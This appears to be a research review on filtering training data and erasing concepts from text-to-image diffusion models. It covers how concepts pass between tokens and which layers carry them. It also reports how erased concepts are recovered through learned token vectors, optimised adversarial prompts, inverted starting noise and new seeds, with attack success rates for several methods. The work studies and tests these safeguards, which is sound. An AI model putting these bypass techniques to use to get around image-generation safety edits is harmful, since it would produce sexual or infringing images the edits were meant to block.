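No filter finds every picture of a concept, so it matters how many examples a model can train on without learning it. Okawa and colleagues varied the number of pictures of one combination of size, colour and shape from 0 to 300. The model began changing colours with about ten pictures of large blue circles, but it learned to change shapes only after the number of large red triangles passed a higher threshold. They conclude that a developer may not need a perfect filter, as long as the number of remaining examples stays below the threshold.

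*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimates how many training pictures image generators, including several versions of Stable Diffusion, need before they closely imitate a person's face or an artist's style. It compares the number of pictures in the training data with the closeness of the imitation for many celebrities, politicians and artists. Imitation improves sharply at between 200 and 700 pictures, depending on the model and the type of concept. The estimates come from comparing different people within one model. Confirming them would require training many models with different numbers of pictures of the same person, which would be very expensive.

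The study also shows how a filter based on names can fail. One actor seemed to be an exception because the model imitated her well with only 172 pictures under one spelling of her name. The data contained another 12,177 under a spelling that differed by one letter. Blocking only the first spelling would have removed about 1% of her pictures.

Suppose a filter catches 94% of the pictures of a concept. A painter with 3,000 pictures in the data would have 180 left, below the estimated range, but one with 20,000 would have 1,200 left, well above it. The filter would leave even more pictures of a broad category such as cats, which may appear in millions of pictures.

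A team led by Ana-Maria Cretu studied whether developers can prevent abuse by removing a broad category, all pictures of children, from the training data. Its paper, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. The team evaluated more than twenty automated ways of detecting children in pictures, and the detection rate was at most about 94%, according to *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026).

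The researchers then trained generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and compared how hard it was to obtain a picture of a child wearing glasses, which served as a harmless substitute for harmful images. Filtering made this only modestly harder. They conclude that current filters offer limited protection for closed-weight models and none for open-weight ones.

Filtering also changed related concepts. When the prompt was "mother", the unfiltered models often drew a woman with a baby. Koltermann reports that the filtered models left out the baby, as intended, but also made the women look noticeably older.

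### Learning to paint from photographs

Even a nearly perfect filter may not keep a concept out of a model for long. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator only on photographs, then tested whether it could learn painters' styles from a few examples.

The researchers started with a large collection of photographs and removed those whose captions mentioned art or whose content resembled it, which left 9.11 million. They trained the denoiser and the image compressor from scratch on these. They used BERT as the text encoder because it was trained only on text, whereas CLIP's training images included art. They estimate that more than 191 million of the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, about a third, contained artwork.

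In a sample of 10,000 pictures from the filtered collection, about 0.7% still contained art, mostly sculptures, art installations and logos. None of the sampled pictures contained a painting, although a sample of that size could easily miss a few hundred paintings in the full collection.

For each of 17 artists, Ren and colleagues trained a small adapter on between 9 and 50 paintings, about 22 on average. They then showed people three of an artist's works and asked which of two generated pictures matched the style better. After removing unreliable answers, they had 2,242 responses from 42 people:

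- Participants preferred the photo-only model with its adapter 76.2% of the time over Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name.
- The photo-only model performed about as well as Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same kind of adapter.
- Participants chose the photo-only model only 31.5% of the time over Stable Diffusion 1.4 combined with StyleAligned, a method that copies the style of a reference picture without further training.

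StyleAligned worked poorly on the photo-only model itself, where its style score fell from 0.47 to 0.22. Stable Diffusion therefore still had an advantage from having seen millions of artworks, but a small amount of training made up for much of that advantage.

The photographs seem to have supplied much of what the model needed. Ren and colleagues estimated which training pictures contributed most to a result. For a picture in Picasso's style, the top five were all paintings from the small set of examples, but for pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top matches were photographs. A style may be largely a new way of using colours, shapes and light that the model has already learned. If so, a few examples are enough to teach it.

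This gives some support to data filtering, because a company could train a general model without art and add only the styles of artists who agree. But anyone else with a few of an artist's paintings could add that artist's style too, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the training data may not be enough to protect artists. The result also makes recovery tests harder to interpret, because training an erased model on a few examples may itself teach it the concept.

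### Difficulty, quality and generality

Filtering the training data still makes misuse harder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 can imitate a painter when a user types the painter's name, whereas the photo-only model can do so only after someone collects paintings and trains an adapter. Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles like this reduce harm even when they cannot prevent it, because many people will not make the effort. Once someone shares an adapter, though, others need less effort to imitate the painter.

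It is unclear how large the obstacle is for image generators. The tenfold advantage in language models may not carry over, because medicine consists of many separate facts that a model cannot work out from other text, whereas a painting style builds on what a model learns from photographs. But further training does not always fill a gap easily. In one experiment, Okawa and colleagues trained a model on data in which the only small shapes were blue and the properties were hard to tell apart. The model drew small triangles when asked for small circles, and fine-tuning it on the missing combinations made it forget others it had learned.

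If filtering leaves only a few examples of a concept, the model may also render it badly. *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (2025) finds that models learn small-scale structure first and need more data to learn larger structure. With a moderate amount of data, they produce images that are coherent in each part but not as a whole. The same may happen to a single concept with few examples, so a model might draw a bicycle with convincing wheels and spokes but a frame that doesn't connect the wheels. That would be a safeguard where the harm depends on realism, but not where a rough likeness is enough to cause it.

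How much generality a model loses depends on how closely the concept is tied to ordinary pictures. A developer can remove most paintings from a collection of photographs without losing much else. Pictures of children also show parents, toys and playgrounds, so removing them changes what the model learns about all of these. OpenAI removed about 5% of DALL·E 2's training data, and most of the removed pictures did not violate its policy. The photo-only model had an FID (lower is better) of 23.6 on a standard set of everyday pictures, compared with 12.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. But it had trained on far fewer pictures, so the missing art is probably not the main reason for the difference.

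Data filtering is also the least flexible of the controls. A company has to choose which concepts to block before training, and if it later discovers that it missed one, it must train a new model or fall back on editing the old one.

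## Whether a concept is carried only where its name appears

UCE edits an existing model by redirecting the vector for "cat" to an anchor. But attention layers mix information between tokens, so the vectors for the padding and for other words in the prompt, such as "red" or "chair", may also contain something about the cat. The denoiser might still draw a cat from those vectors after the edit. A path like this, through tokens that do not name the concept, is an indirect route.

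### How CLIP and T5 mix tokens

CLIP's text encoder works in one direction. In each attention layer, the token at position $i$ attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so it receives

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

where $v_j$ is the value of token $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight. In "a cat on a red chair", the first "a" receives nothing from "cat", but every later token can.

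Most of the later tokens are padding. Stable Diffusion extends each prompt to 77 tokens by repeating the end-of-text token (Zhuang, Hu and Gao, *Magnet*, 2024). If each word is one token, the prompt and its start and end markers fill 8 positions, and padding fills the other 69. "Cat" can therefore influence 75 of the 77 vectors. Many language models use a mask to keep information about the text out of the padding, but CLIP doesn't use one, according to *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024).

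The end-of-text token matters most, because CLIP's training compares only this token's vector with the picture, which pushes a summary of the whole prompt into it. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) used SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP, to generate pictures from the end-of-text vector alone. These pictures matched the prompt 62% of the time, compared with 73% for pictures generated from the full set of vectors.

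In T5, the sum runs over all the tokens, so even the first "a" can receive information from "cat". To find out how much information T5 mixes between tokens, Kaplan and colleagues encoded 1,053 prompts for FLUX.1 schnell. They kept the vectors of one word or phrase at a time and replaced the rest with vectors from a prompt made only of padding. They then used a vision-language model to assess what the resulting picture showed.

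For 89% of the words and phrases, a single token was enough to produce the object or property. "Gate" alone, for example, produced San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge. Little of this meaning reached other words in the prompt. In "a green dog", the vector for "dog" showed no visible trace of green. Across 15,950 pairs of words or phrases from the same prompt, one produced the other in about 11% of cases. Excluding pairs that naturally belong together, such as "old" and "man", lowered this to 6.5%.

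This is the best evidence against widespread indirect routes in T5. Still, a prompt usually contains several other words, and if the pairs were independent, a concept mentioned alongside five other items would have about a 43% chance of showing up in the vectors of at least one of them. The test also counts only traces strong enough to produce the object on their own, so it misses weak traces that might add up.

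Mixing can completely change a word's meaning. In "a pool by a table", generating an image from only the vector for "pool" produced a pool table. In FLUX, mixing went in both directions about equally often, as expected from T5. In SANA, whose encoder works in one direction like CLIP, Kaplan and colleagues found mixing in 17% of pairs.

### What the padding contains

In Stable Diffusion, the vectors that follow a prompt's last word can determine a property that an earlier word names. Zhuang and colleagues took prompts such as "blue apple" and replaced some of the vectors with those from the same prompt without the colour. When they replaced the end-of-text and padding vectors, the pictures looked realistic but lost the unusual colour, although the vector for "blue" was still in place. Replacing only the vector for "apple" did not have this effect.

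Padding tokens can also mix several objects. For a prompt with a bird and a car, the attention maps of the two words covered separate areas, but the maps of the padding tokens mixed the two objects. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot adjust one concept in the padding without affecting the others. That would be a problem for any edit meant to remove a cat from the padding and leave the chair.

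However, the denoiser may not need the padding. In *Padding Tone*, Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025) replaced the padding vectors with those from a prompt made only of padding, using 500 prompts with ten seeds each. In Stable Diffusion 2, the pictures matched the prompts about as well as before, while pictures generated from the original padding alone matched the prompts badly. Stable Diffusion XL did not use the padding either.

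The two results are compatible because Zhuang and colleagues replaced the end-of-text token and the padding together, and replacing the end-of-text token may have caused most of the colour loss. In Toker and colleagues' tests with Stable Diffusion 2, pictures generated from that token alone had a CLIP score of 0.31, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt.

Padding mattered more in two models whose developers had trained the encoder as part of the image generator. In one, pictures generated from the padding alone matched the prompts better than those generated from the words alone. Training an encoder can therefore move information into the padding. Editing a text encoder also involves training, though with different objectives, so developers should check the padding after an edit even if it didn't matter before.

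### Hiding the tokens that name a concept

Zhou and colleagues, who developed Uni-AdaVD, tested which tokens in a prompt carry a concept. They separated the content tokens, which describe the subject and its properties, from the end-of-text tokens, then set the attention values of one group to zero and left the other group unchanged.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, masking the content tokens removed the cartoon dog Snoopy, while masking the end-of-text tokens worked better for nudity. Zhou and colleagues explain that information about a named character is concentrated near the last token of its name, while a concept that no single word expresses builds up towards the end of the prompt. In FLUX, neither mask reliably removed the concept. They attribute this to the T5 text encoder spreading the information over the whole sequence.

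They designed their erasure method around these results. For CLIP, the method represents a named concept with the vector of the name's last token. For a diffuse concept, it averages the vectors from that token through the end-of-text token. For T5, it averages the vectors of all tokens except the end-of-text token and padding.

The masking evidence is weak because Zhou and colleagues show example pictures but give no success rates. The Snoopy result is also hard to reconcile with the finding that the end-of-text token alone usually produces a matching picture. If that token holds a summary of the prompt, Snoopy should often still appear when the content tokens are hidden. The difference may come from the model version, the choice of character or the use of zeros instead of blank padding.

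The explanation for FLUX is also uncertain. Kaplan and colleagues found that one or two T5 tokens usually hold most of a phrase's meaning, which does not seem to fit the idea that information is spread over the whole sequence. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 1.4 have different denoisers as well as different encoders, so comparing the two models cannot separate the effects of these components. FLUX also receives a summary of the prompt from a CLIP encoder, which a mask on the attention values would not hide.

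### Aligning every token or only the concept's own

A comparison in the appendix to TEA measures the practical cost of ignoring other tokens. TEA retrains the text encoder until a discriminator can no longer tell concept prompts from harmless ones. Farashah and colleagues marked by hand which tokens expressed the concept in each training prompt. They then trained a second version in which the discriminator saw only those tokens, with the other settings unchanged. The table gives attack success rates for sexual images on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using three published sets of prompts:

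| Tokens aligned | First set | Second set | Third set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 93.2% | 98.1% | 86.4% | 92.6% |
| Only the concept's own | 28.3% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 11.8% |
| All except padding | 1.2% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

Farashah and colleagues attribute the gap to the mixing of information between tokens. If a developer pairs "a cat on a red chair" with "a cushion on a red chair", the vectors for "red" and "chair" differ between the two prompts, because each word's vector also depends on the words before it. If training ignores the vectors for these shared words, the denoiser can still use that difference. Some concept prompts also describe the concept in a whole sentence, so there is no particular word to mark.

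The concept's own tokens still account for most of the effect. Aligning them alone lowered the average by about 81 percentage points, and aligning the other tokens as well lowered it by another 11. Most of that further drop came from one set of prompts, and on another set the two versions did equally well.

Some of that gain may come from a stronger edit. Aligning all the tokens changed ordinary pictures more, with an FID of 46.5 compared with 42.9 (lower is better). Farashah and colleagues did not test whether a stronger edit to the concept's own tokens would have worked as well. The benefit may also be smaller for a named character, because sexual content is the kind of concept that Zhou and colleagues found near the end of the prompt.

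TEA does not align the padding, yet the attack success rate fell to 1.1%. The edit changes the padding vectors too, because CLIP computes them with the same parameters and from the same earlier tokens.

### Locating a concept inside the networks

If a concept passes through only a few layers, a developer could block it there, whichever tokens carry it. Lee et al. and Farashah et al. both chose to edit the text encoder partly because of an experiment on Stable Diffusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao et al., 2023).

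The experiment used three runs with the same prompt:

1. The normal run generates a picture of, say, a cat.
2. The corrupted run adds noise to the initial vector for "cat", so the picture no longer matches the prompt.
3. The restored run repeats the corrupted one but copies the activity of a single layer from the normal run.

If the cat returns in the third run, that layer can carry enough information to produce it. In the CLIP encoder, this happened only in the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject's name. In the denoiser, many layers had some effect, and which layers did so varied between styles, objects, colours and actions.

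In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on other models and found the single location again in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They did not find it in Stable Diffusion XL, which has two CLIP encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. They suggest that it appears only when a generator uses one CLIP encoder by itself. TEA nevertheless works on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three encoders, so editing an encoder does not seem to require a single location.

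Basu, Rezaei and colleagues also gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the artist's name, while giving all the other layers the full prompt. In Stable Diffusion XL, withholding the name from 3 of the 70 cross-attention layers removed the style, and for objects 5 layers were enough. A concept can therefore look widely distributed when researchers test whether restoring one layer brings it back, but concentrated when they test whether withholding its name from a few particular layers removes it.

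Newer transformer generators vary too. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, measured how much text token $j$ adds to image token $i$ in each block:

$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j} = \Bigl\lVert \sum_h A^h_{ij}\, v^h_j\, W^h_o \Bigr\rVert .$$

The sum runs over the block's attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention computation. $A^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the token's value, and $W^h_o$ is the matrix that converts the result into the block's output. The researchers ranked the blocks by this measure and gave the highest-ranked blocks a neutral prompt, for example one with "a character" instead of "the Batman".

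In PixArt-α, intervening on four blocks was enough to remove the styles of about 80% of the artists tested. Removing Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's took about twelve. In FLUX, withholding the name worked much better for copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities than for animals.

These tests locate the layers through which the prompt's information enters the picture, but the parameters that determine what a cat looks like may be elsewhere. Editing those layers can stop a prompt for a cat from working without removing the denoiser's ability to draw one.

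Basu, Rezaei and colleagues traced some artistic styles to a subset of neurons. But *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) argues that switching off a neuron can damage unrelated pictures, because a neuron often responds to several concepts. Its method instead looks for combinations of neural activity that correspond to a single concept.

### What joint attention adds

In joint-attention generators, the text tokens keep changing inside the denoiser. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) describes this as a clear difference from the older design. Padding tokens that contain no information about the cat when they leave the encoder can therefore acquire some later.

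Toker and colleagues showed this by testing FLUX's padding in two ways. First, they replaced vectors once, as they left the encoder. The pictures generated from padding alone then matched the prompt hardly better than pictures from a blank prompt. In the second test, they replaced tokens before every attention block at every denoising step. The table gives CLIP similarities from this test:

| Tokens kept in the denoiser | Similarity to the prompt | Similarity to the normal picture |
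|---|---|---|
| All | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Prompt tokens only | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Padding only | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| None (all blank padding) | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The padding had gained a lot of information inside the denoiser, mostly about appearance. For "two dogs writing poetry", the picture generated from the padding alone had several visual features of the normal one but not the writing. Toker and colleagues suggest that the denoiser uses padding as temporary storage.

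The padding could have received this information from the prompt's words or from the unfinished picture, since joint attention allows both. Li and colleagues' work on Qwen-Image gives more direct evidence that the picture can be the source, because the fixed tokens there received the object's identity from the image tokens.

This creates a loop through which an erased concept could return. Suppose an edit removes the cat from most text vectors but leaves a weak trace in one. If that trace causes the image tokens to begin forming a cat, they can pass information about it to text tokens that the edit had cleaned, and later blocks can pass it back to the image. At the next denoising step, the text tokens start again from the encoder's vectors, but the latent keeps whatever has formed. Toker et al. and Li et al. studied unedited models, so they show that the path exists but not that an erased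 concept returns along it.

Joint attention can strengthen a weak signal, but if no text vector contains anything about the cat, the cat has to come from the seed or another input. In image editing, that input can be a reference picture, whose tokens can join the same sequence, as *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes. A cat in the picture then reaches the denoiser without passing through the text encoder.

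### Masking as causal evidence

Masking gives better evidence than attention maps, and it can test both whether a token is sufficient and whether it is necessary. If keeping only the vector for "Gate" still produces the bridge, that vector is sufficient. It is also necessary if the bridge disappears when "Gate" is hidden. Kaplan and colleagues mainly tested sufficiency, while Zhou and colleagues tested necessity.

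Masking one token at a time can be misleading when several tokens carry the same information. Suppose the word "cat" and the end-of-text token can each produce a cat alone. Masking either one leaves the cat in the image, so each looks unimportant, even though together they carry the whole concept. When masking fails to remove a concept, as in FLUX, several tokens may therefore each carry enough to produce it, rather than each carrying a small part.

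The result of hiding tokens also depends on what replaces them. A denoiser may never have received zeros during training, so an object may disappear because the input is unusual. Blank padding is a safer replacement because the denoiser has processed it before. The FLUX padding experiment shows that the result also depends on when the tokens are examined, since the same tokens looked empty at the encoder's output but informative inside the denoiser.

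The vectors can also contain information about an object that is missing from the image. When FLUX failed to draw some requested objects, Kaplan and colleagues used T5 to turn the vectors back into text, and the text described the object correctly in 67% of these cases. For a tuba that FLUX had not drawn, it was "a musical instrument played by blowing into the mouthpiece". The denoiser had not turned this information into a picture, but another denoiser, or the same one after further training, might be able to.

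### Which edits an indirect route can defeat

The most exposed edits are those that change only the concept's name, but even these can affect other tokens. Suppose that UCE erases one concept with vector $c$ and redirects it to an anchor $a$. Its formula then changes a layer's output for any token vector $u$ by

$$(W - W_0)\,u = \bigl(c^{\top} N^{-1} u\bigr)\, W_0\,(a - c),$$

where $N$ is the matrix that the formula inverts. The output for every token moves along the same line, and the number $c^{\top} N^{-1} u$ sets how far.

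If the vector for "chair" contains some of the vector for "cat", the edit can weaken that trace of "cat" too. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of overlap to prove that UCE can damage concepts the developer wants to keep. The edit misses any trace that doesn't overlap with $c$, and the summary in the end-of-text token might be one. Whether mixing defeats UCE therefore depends on both which tokens contain the trace and how the encoder represents it.

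Other methods cover more of the tokens that can carry a concept. MACE changes the keys and values of the words around the name, and TEA aligns every token except padding. ESD trains on the denoiser's whole prediction, so it does not matter which token causes the cat to appear. But its training prompt is just the concept's name, so training covers the end-of-text token and padding but not the words around the name in a longer request.

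Joint attention makes it harder to block a concept by changing text values during generation. Uni-AdaVD doesn't change FLUX's image tokens or later blocks, so information about the concept could bypass the edit there. This may be one reason it removed less from FLUX than from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but ESD and UCE also did worse on FLUX, so the difference doesn't prove that information took an indirect route.

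Indirect routes cannot produce a concept that the denoiser is unable to draw, and they do not affect an output check. They also do not explain every unwanted result. When "video game plumber" produces Mario, the prompt contains no name that could have left a trace in the other tokens. The denoiser associates the ordinary meaning of those words with the character, so an edit could remove every trace of the name "Mario" from every token and still leave that association in place.

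## Whether an erased concept can still be generated

When an edited generator stops drawing cats on request, it may have lost the ability to draw them, or only the link between the request and the picture. Park and colleagues' toy models could draw small blue circles before they responded to requests for them, which shows that an ability can exist without that link even in an unedited model.

Park and colleagues trained the same model five times, saved copies during training, and asked each copy in several ways for a small blue circle, a combination missing from the training data. The ordinary input began to work after about 8,000 training steps in some runs and never worked in others. Strengthening the "blue" component inside the model and exaggerating the colour in the input both worked in every run from about 6,000 steps. Neither method worked before then, which suggests that they relied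 on an ability the model had just acquired, rather than simply putting the blue circle into the model.

The researchers also took the input-processing part of a finished model and installed it in the earlier copies. Those copies then drew small blue circles on request, starting from about the point in training when the interventions had begun to work. The later training therefore seems mainly to have connected the input to an existing ability.

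The gap was wider in a model trained on celebrity photographs that included no women in hats. It never learned to draw a woman in a hat on request in 2 million training steps, but after roughly 500,000 steps, changing its internal state produced one. Park and colleagues compare this to cognitive scientists' distinction between competence (having an ability) and performance (using it when asked). Only tests on models that have had a concept erased can show whether they keep the ability to generate it.

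### Avoidance and removal

Bayes' rule helps to separate avoidance from removal, the two accounts of erasure that Lu and colleagues propose. The probability that a model produces a picture $x$ for a prompt $c$ is

$$P(x \mid c) \propto P(x)\,P(c \mid x).$$

The first factor is how likely the model is to produce the picture without a prompt, and the second is how strongly it associates the picture with the prompt. Avoidance weakens this association, so the prompt no longer steers the model towards the concept. Removal makes pictures of the concept less likely, whatever the prompt.

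Suppose that 1% of the pictures a model makes without a prompt show a cat. These numbers are invented for illustration. Let the association with the word "cat" be 0.9 for those pictures and 0.001 for all others. A request for a cat then succeeds with probability

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.90 .$$

An avoidance edit might lower the 0.9 to 0.001, while a removal edit might lower the 1% to 0.001%. After either edit, a request for a cat succeeds about 1% of the time, so testing with the word "cat" does not show which edit was made.

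Another input, such as a description the developer did not think of, might still have the original associations. That input produces a cat 90% of the time after the avoidance edit, but only about 1% of the time after the removal edit. An input that singled out cats much more sharply could bring them back even after the removal edit, so removal is a matter of degree.

UCE and ESD-x edit only cross-attention, so they probably work mostly by avoidance. Gradient ascent and task vectors change the whole denoiser, so they are more likely to remove the concept. Lu and colleagues group these methods the same way but add that the division is not absolute.

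### Seven methods under several tests

To find out which account fits, Lu and colleagues took the seven erasure methods they had compared on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested them with more than ordinary prompts. The tests covered ten objects and three painters' styles and produced more than 100,000 pictures. For the objects, they measured how often an image classifier's top prediction was the erased object. In every test, they kept the edited model's parameters fixed and changed only its inputs or the denoising process.

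Two tests altered the text input. One used a token vector learned from pictures of the concept, and the other used an optimised prompt. In a third test, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model finished the picture. The table shows how often the erased object appeared.

| Method | Concept's name | Learned token vector | Optimised prompt | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps |
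|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 54.8% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% |

The results for UCE fit avoidance well. Given a learned vector, the edited model drew the erased object 71% of the time, compared with 78% for the unedited model given the object's name. ESD-x and RECE behaved similarly. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that learned vectors could recover concepts erased by any of the seven early methods it examined.

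A learned vector recovered the erased concept from ESD-u about half as often as from ESD-x. This may be because ESD-u changes layers that also operate without a prompt, so it probably acts on both factors.

STEREO is harder to classify. It held up well against both text tests, as expected given that it was trained against such inputs, but its share rose to 21% when the original model ran the first ten steps. The denoiser may therefore still be able to draw a concept even when the model resists text inputs.

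The edited model probably does more than add detail to an object that the original model has already drawn in the first ten steps. Given the same kind of start, the task-vector model finished the erased object only 6% of the time. It also drew unrelated concepts more accurately than STEREO did, so general damage does not explain its low rate.

General damage to the model may explain some of the low scores, though. STEREO's accuracy on unrelated concepts was only 53%, compared with 75% for UCE. A model that generates everything less accurately will also generate an erased concept less accurately, even if the edit had no specific effect on that concept.

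The hardest test differed by method. RECE resisted optimised prompts but not learned vectors, while optimised prompts recovered more than learned vectors did after gradient ascent. A developer who ran only the prompt search would have ranked RECE (7.2%) ahead of the task vector (10.3%), but the other tests put the task vector far ahead.

### Inpainting and added noise

Lu and colleagues ran two further tests whose scores are harder to interpret. In one, an inpainting test, they covered the centre of a picture of the erased object and had the edited model fill the gap. The classifier recognised the object in 62% to 69% of the pictures, compared with 78% for the unedited model. At face value, every method failed this test.

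However, the covered square was only about a fifth of the picture, and the classifier was given the whole picture. If most of a church is visible, a classifier may recognise a church whatever the model puts in the middle. Gradient ascent scored 62% here but only 3% when finishing a picture after ten steps, which suggests that the visible part produced much of the score.

The researchers avoided this problem by calculating CLIP scores only for the filled area. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, the task vector 25.9, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. The task vector had resisted learned vectors much better than ESD-u, yet its filled areas matched the concept more closely than ESD-u's did. So the surrounding picture does seem to bring out something that the text tests missed, although the model may partly be continuing nearby shapes and colours.

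The noise test kept the original prompt and added extra random noise during denoising. Lu and colleagues generated 24 pictures for each prompt and scored only the one closest to the concept by CLIP score. The erased object appeared in 21.9% of these selected pictures for UCE, 27.7% for ESD-u and 30.7% for ESD-x. For some concepts, such as churches, this test succeeded where both text tests had failed.

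Choosing the best picture could account for much of this. ESD-u drew the erased object in 1.0% of ordinary pictures. If 24 such pictures were independent, the probability that at least one showed the object would be

$$1 - 0.99^{24} \approx 0.21 ,$$

which is most of the way to 27.7%. For UCE, the same calculation gives 66%, far above the actual score, so either the pictures were not independent or CLIP often chose the wrong one. A fair test of the noise itself would compare it with the best of 24 pictures generated without extra noise.

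Lu and colleagues also report scores of 13% to 21% for two standard sampling rules that add an ordinary amount of noise. The name-prompt results in the table come from a rule that adds none. Erasure may therefore look more effective in a noise-free test than it would to users who choose a different sampling rule.

The noise test is accompanied by a proof sketch that added noise gives the erased concept a nonzero probability of being generated. The proof assumes that the edited denoiser still carries a weak trace of the concept in some latents. Noise can then move the latent into a region where the trace takes effect. This explains how a remaining trace could produce an image of the concept, but it can't establish that a trace remains, because the proof assumes one. The probability may also be negligible.

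### What the edited models draw instead

Erasure methods also differ in what replaces the concept. Lu and colleagues saved models at several stages of erasure and prompted each one with the concept's name. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the pictures changed gradually into something close to the original concept, and different seeds gave similar substitutes. With ESD, the change was abrupt and the substitutes varied widely, much like pictures made without a prompt.

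This is roughly what the two accounts predict. If an edit breaks only the concept's association with its name, the model draws whatever it would have drawn without the name. If an edit makes pictures of the concept themselves unlikely while the name still steers the model, the model should draw the nearest thing it still can. The evidence is only suggestive, because it depends mainly on comparing example pictures.

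For the final version of the study, the researchers added a test that uses a small classifier to steer the denoising process. The classifier estimates how likely it is that an unfinished latent shows the concept, and each step moves the latent in the direction that raises this estimate. This brought back traces of concepts even in models where other tests had failed to recover them. But the classifier had also learned what the concept looks like, so some of what appeared in the images may have come from the classifier.

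Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing erasure methods rely on avoidance. The results for UCE, ESD-x and RECE strongly support this, because several quite different inputs brought the concept back. The conclusion is less certain for the other methods. The study covered only objects and painting styles, not actions, relationships between objects or abstract ideas such as violence.

### Learned vectors and starting noise

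*M-ErasureBench* (December 2025) tests a different set of concepts and inputs. Weng, Liao and colleagues erased ten everyday categories, including cats, trucks and aeroplanes, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains small added modules to resist adversarial prompts. They then measured how often an object detector found the erased category in the generated pictures. This rate was 96.1% for the unedited model with ordinary prompts.

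| Input to the edited model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Vector learned on the unedited model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Vector learned on the edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Starting noise computed with the unedited model, no prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Starting noise computed with the edited model, no prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

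The scores for ordinary prompts are much higher than those Lu and colleagues reported. A detector only has to find something that resembles a truck, whereas their classifier had to rank the erased object above every alternative. The categories also differ, so it is safer to compare inputs within each study than percentages between studies.

The two kinds of learned vector differ only in which model the researchers used to learn them. A vector that evoked the concept in the unedited model did so only 36% of the time after the UCE edit, so the edit affected more than the name. But a vector learned on the edited model evoked the concept 90% of the time, so text inputs that produce it still existed, in a different place from before. One would expect these results if the edit had broken old associations but left the model able to generate the pictures.

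Someone without access to the edited model's parameters has to use vectors learned elsewhere, and so recovers less. This protection is unreliable, though. When Weng and colleagues slightly altered the pictures they used to learn the vectors, recovery without access rose to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE, but barely changed for Receler.

Receler's training against adversarial prompts clearly helped. Its score did not rise under adversarial prompts, and it was much lower than the other methods' scores with a vector learned on the edited model. The training did little against the last kind of input in the table, which is starting noise chosen to lead back to a picture of the concept. Weng and colleagues found this noise by running the denoising process backwards from the picture. When they used the edited model for both the backward and forward runs and gave no prompt, all three methods reproduced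 the concept more than 92% of the time.

Those last figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the starting noise contains information about a picture of the concept. Weng and colleagues treat them as the most severe failure of erasure, which is fair as a description of what an image-editing service would produce. The learned vectors are better evidence of what the denoiser has kept, though they too come from pictures.

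The same kind of starting noise produced the erased concept less often when the prompt named it than when there was no prompt, although still more than half the time. This would fit an edit that works by avoidance, because the name would steer the model away from the concept. But any strong prompt can also disturb the reconstruction of a picture, so the evidence is not decisive.

Weng and colleagues propose IRECE, a remedy that acts during generation. It uses attention maps to find where the erased concept is forming in the unfinished image, then replaces that part of the latent with fresh noise. In the hardest setting, recovery of erased concepts fell from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. Like other controls on sampling, IRECE suits hosted services rather than open-weight models.

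### Ordinary prompts and new seeds

The tests so far use inputs that an ordinary user would rarely provide. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (September 2026), Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues report that even a normal prompt that looks safe with one seed often produces the erased concept with another.

They generated one picture from each of 200 prompts for sexual images, using the seed that came with the benchmark. They then generated 20 more from each prompt with other random seeds, which made 4,000 pictures for each method, and counted how many a detector flagged. Finally, they measured how often the prompts that passed with the first seed failed with other seeds.

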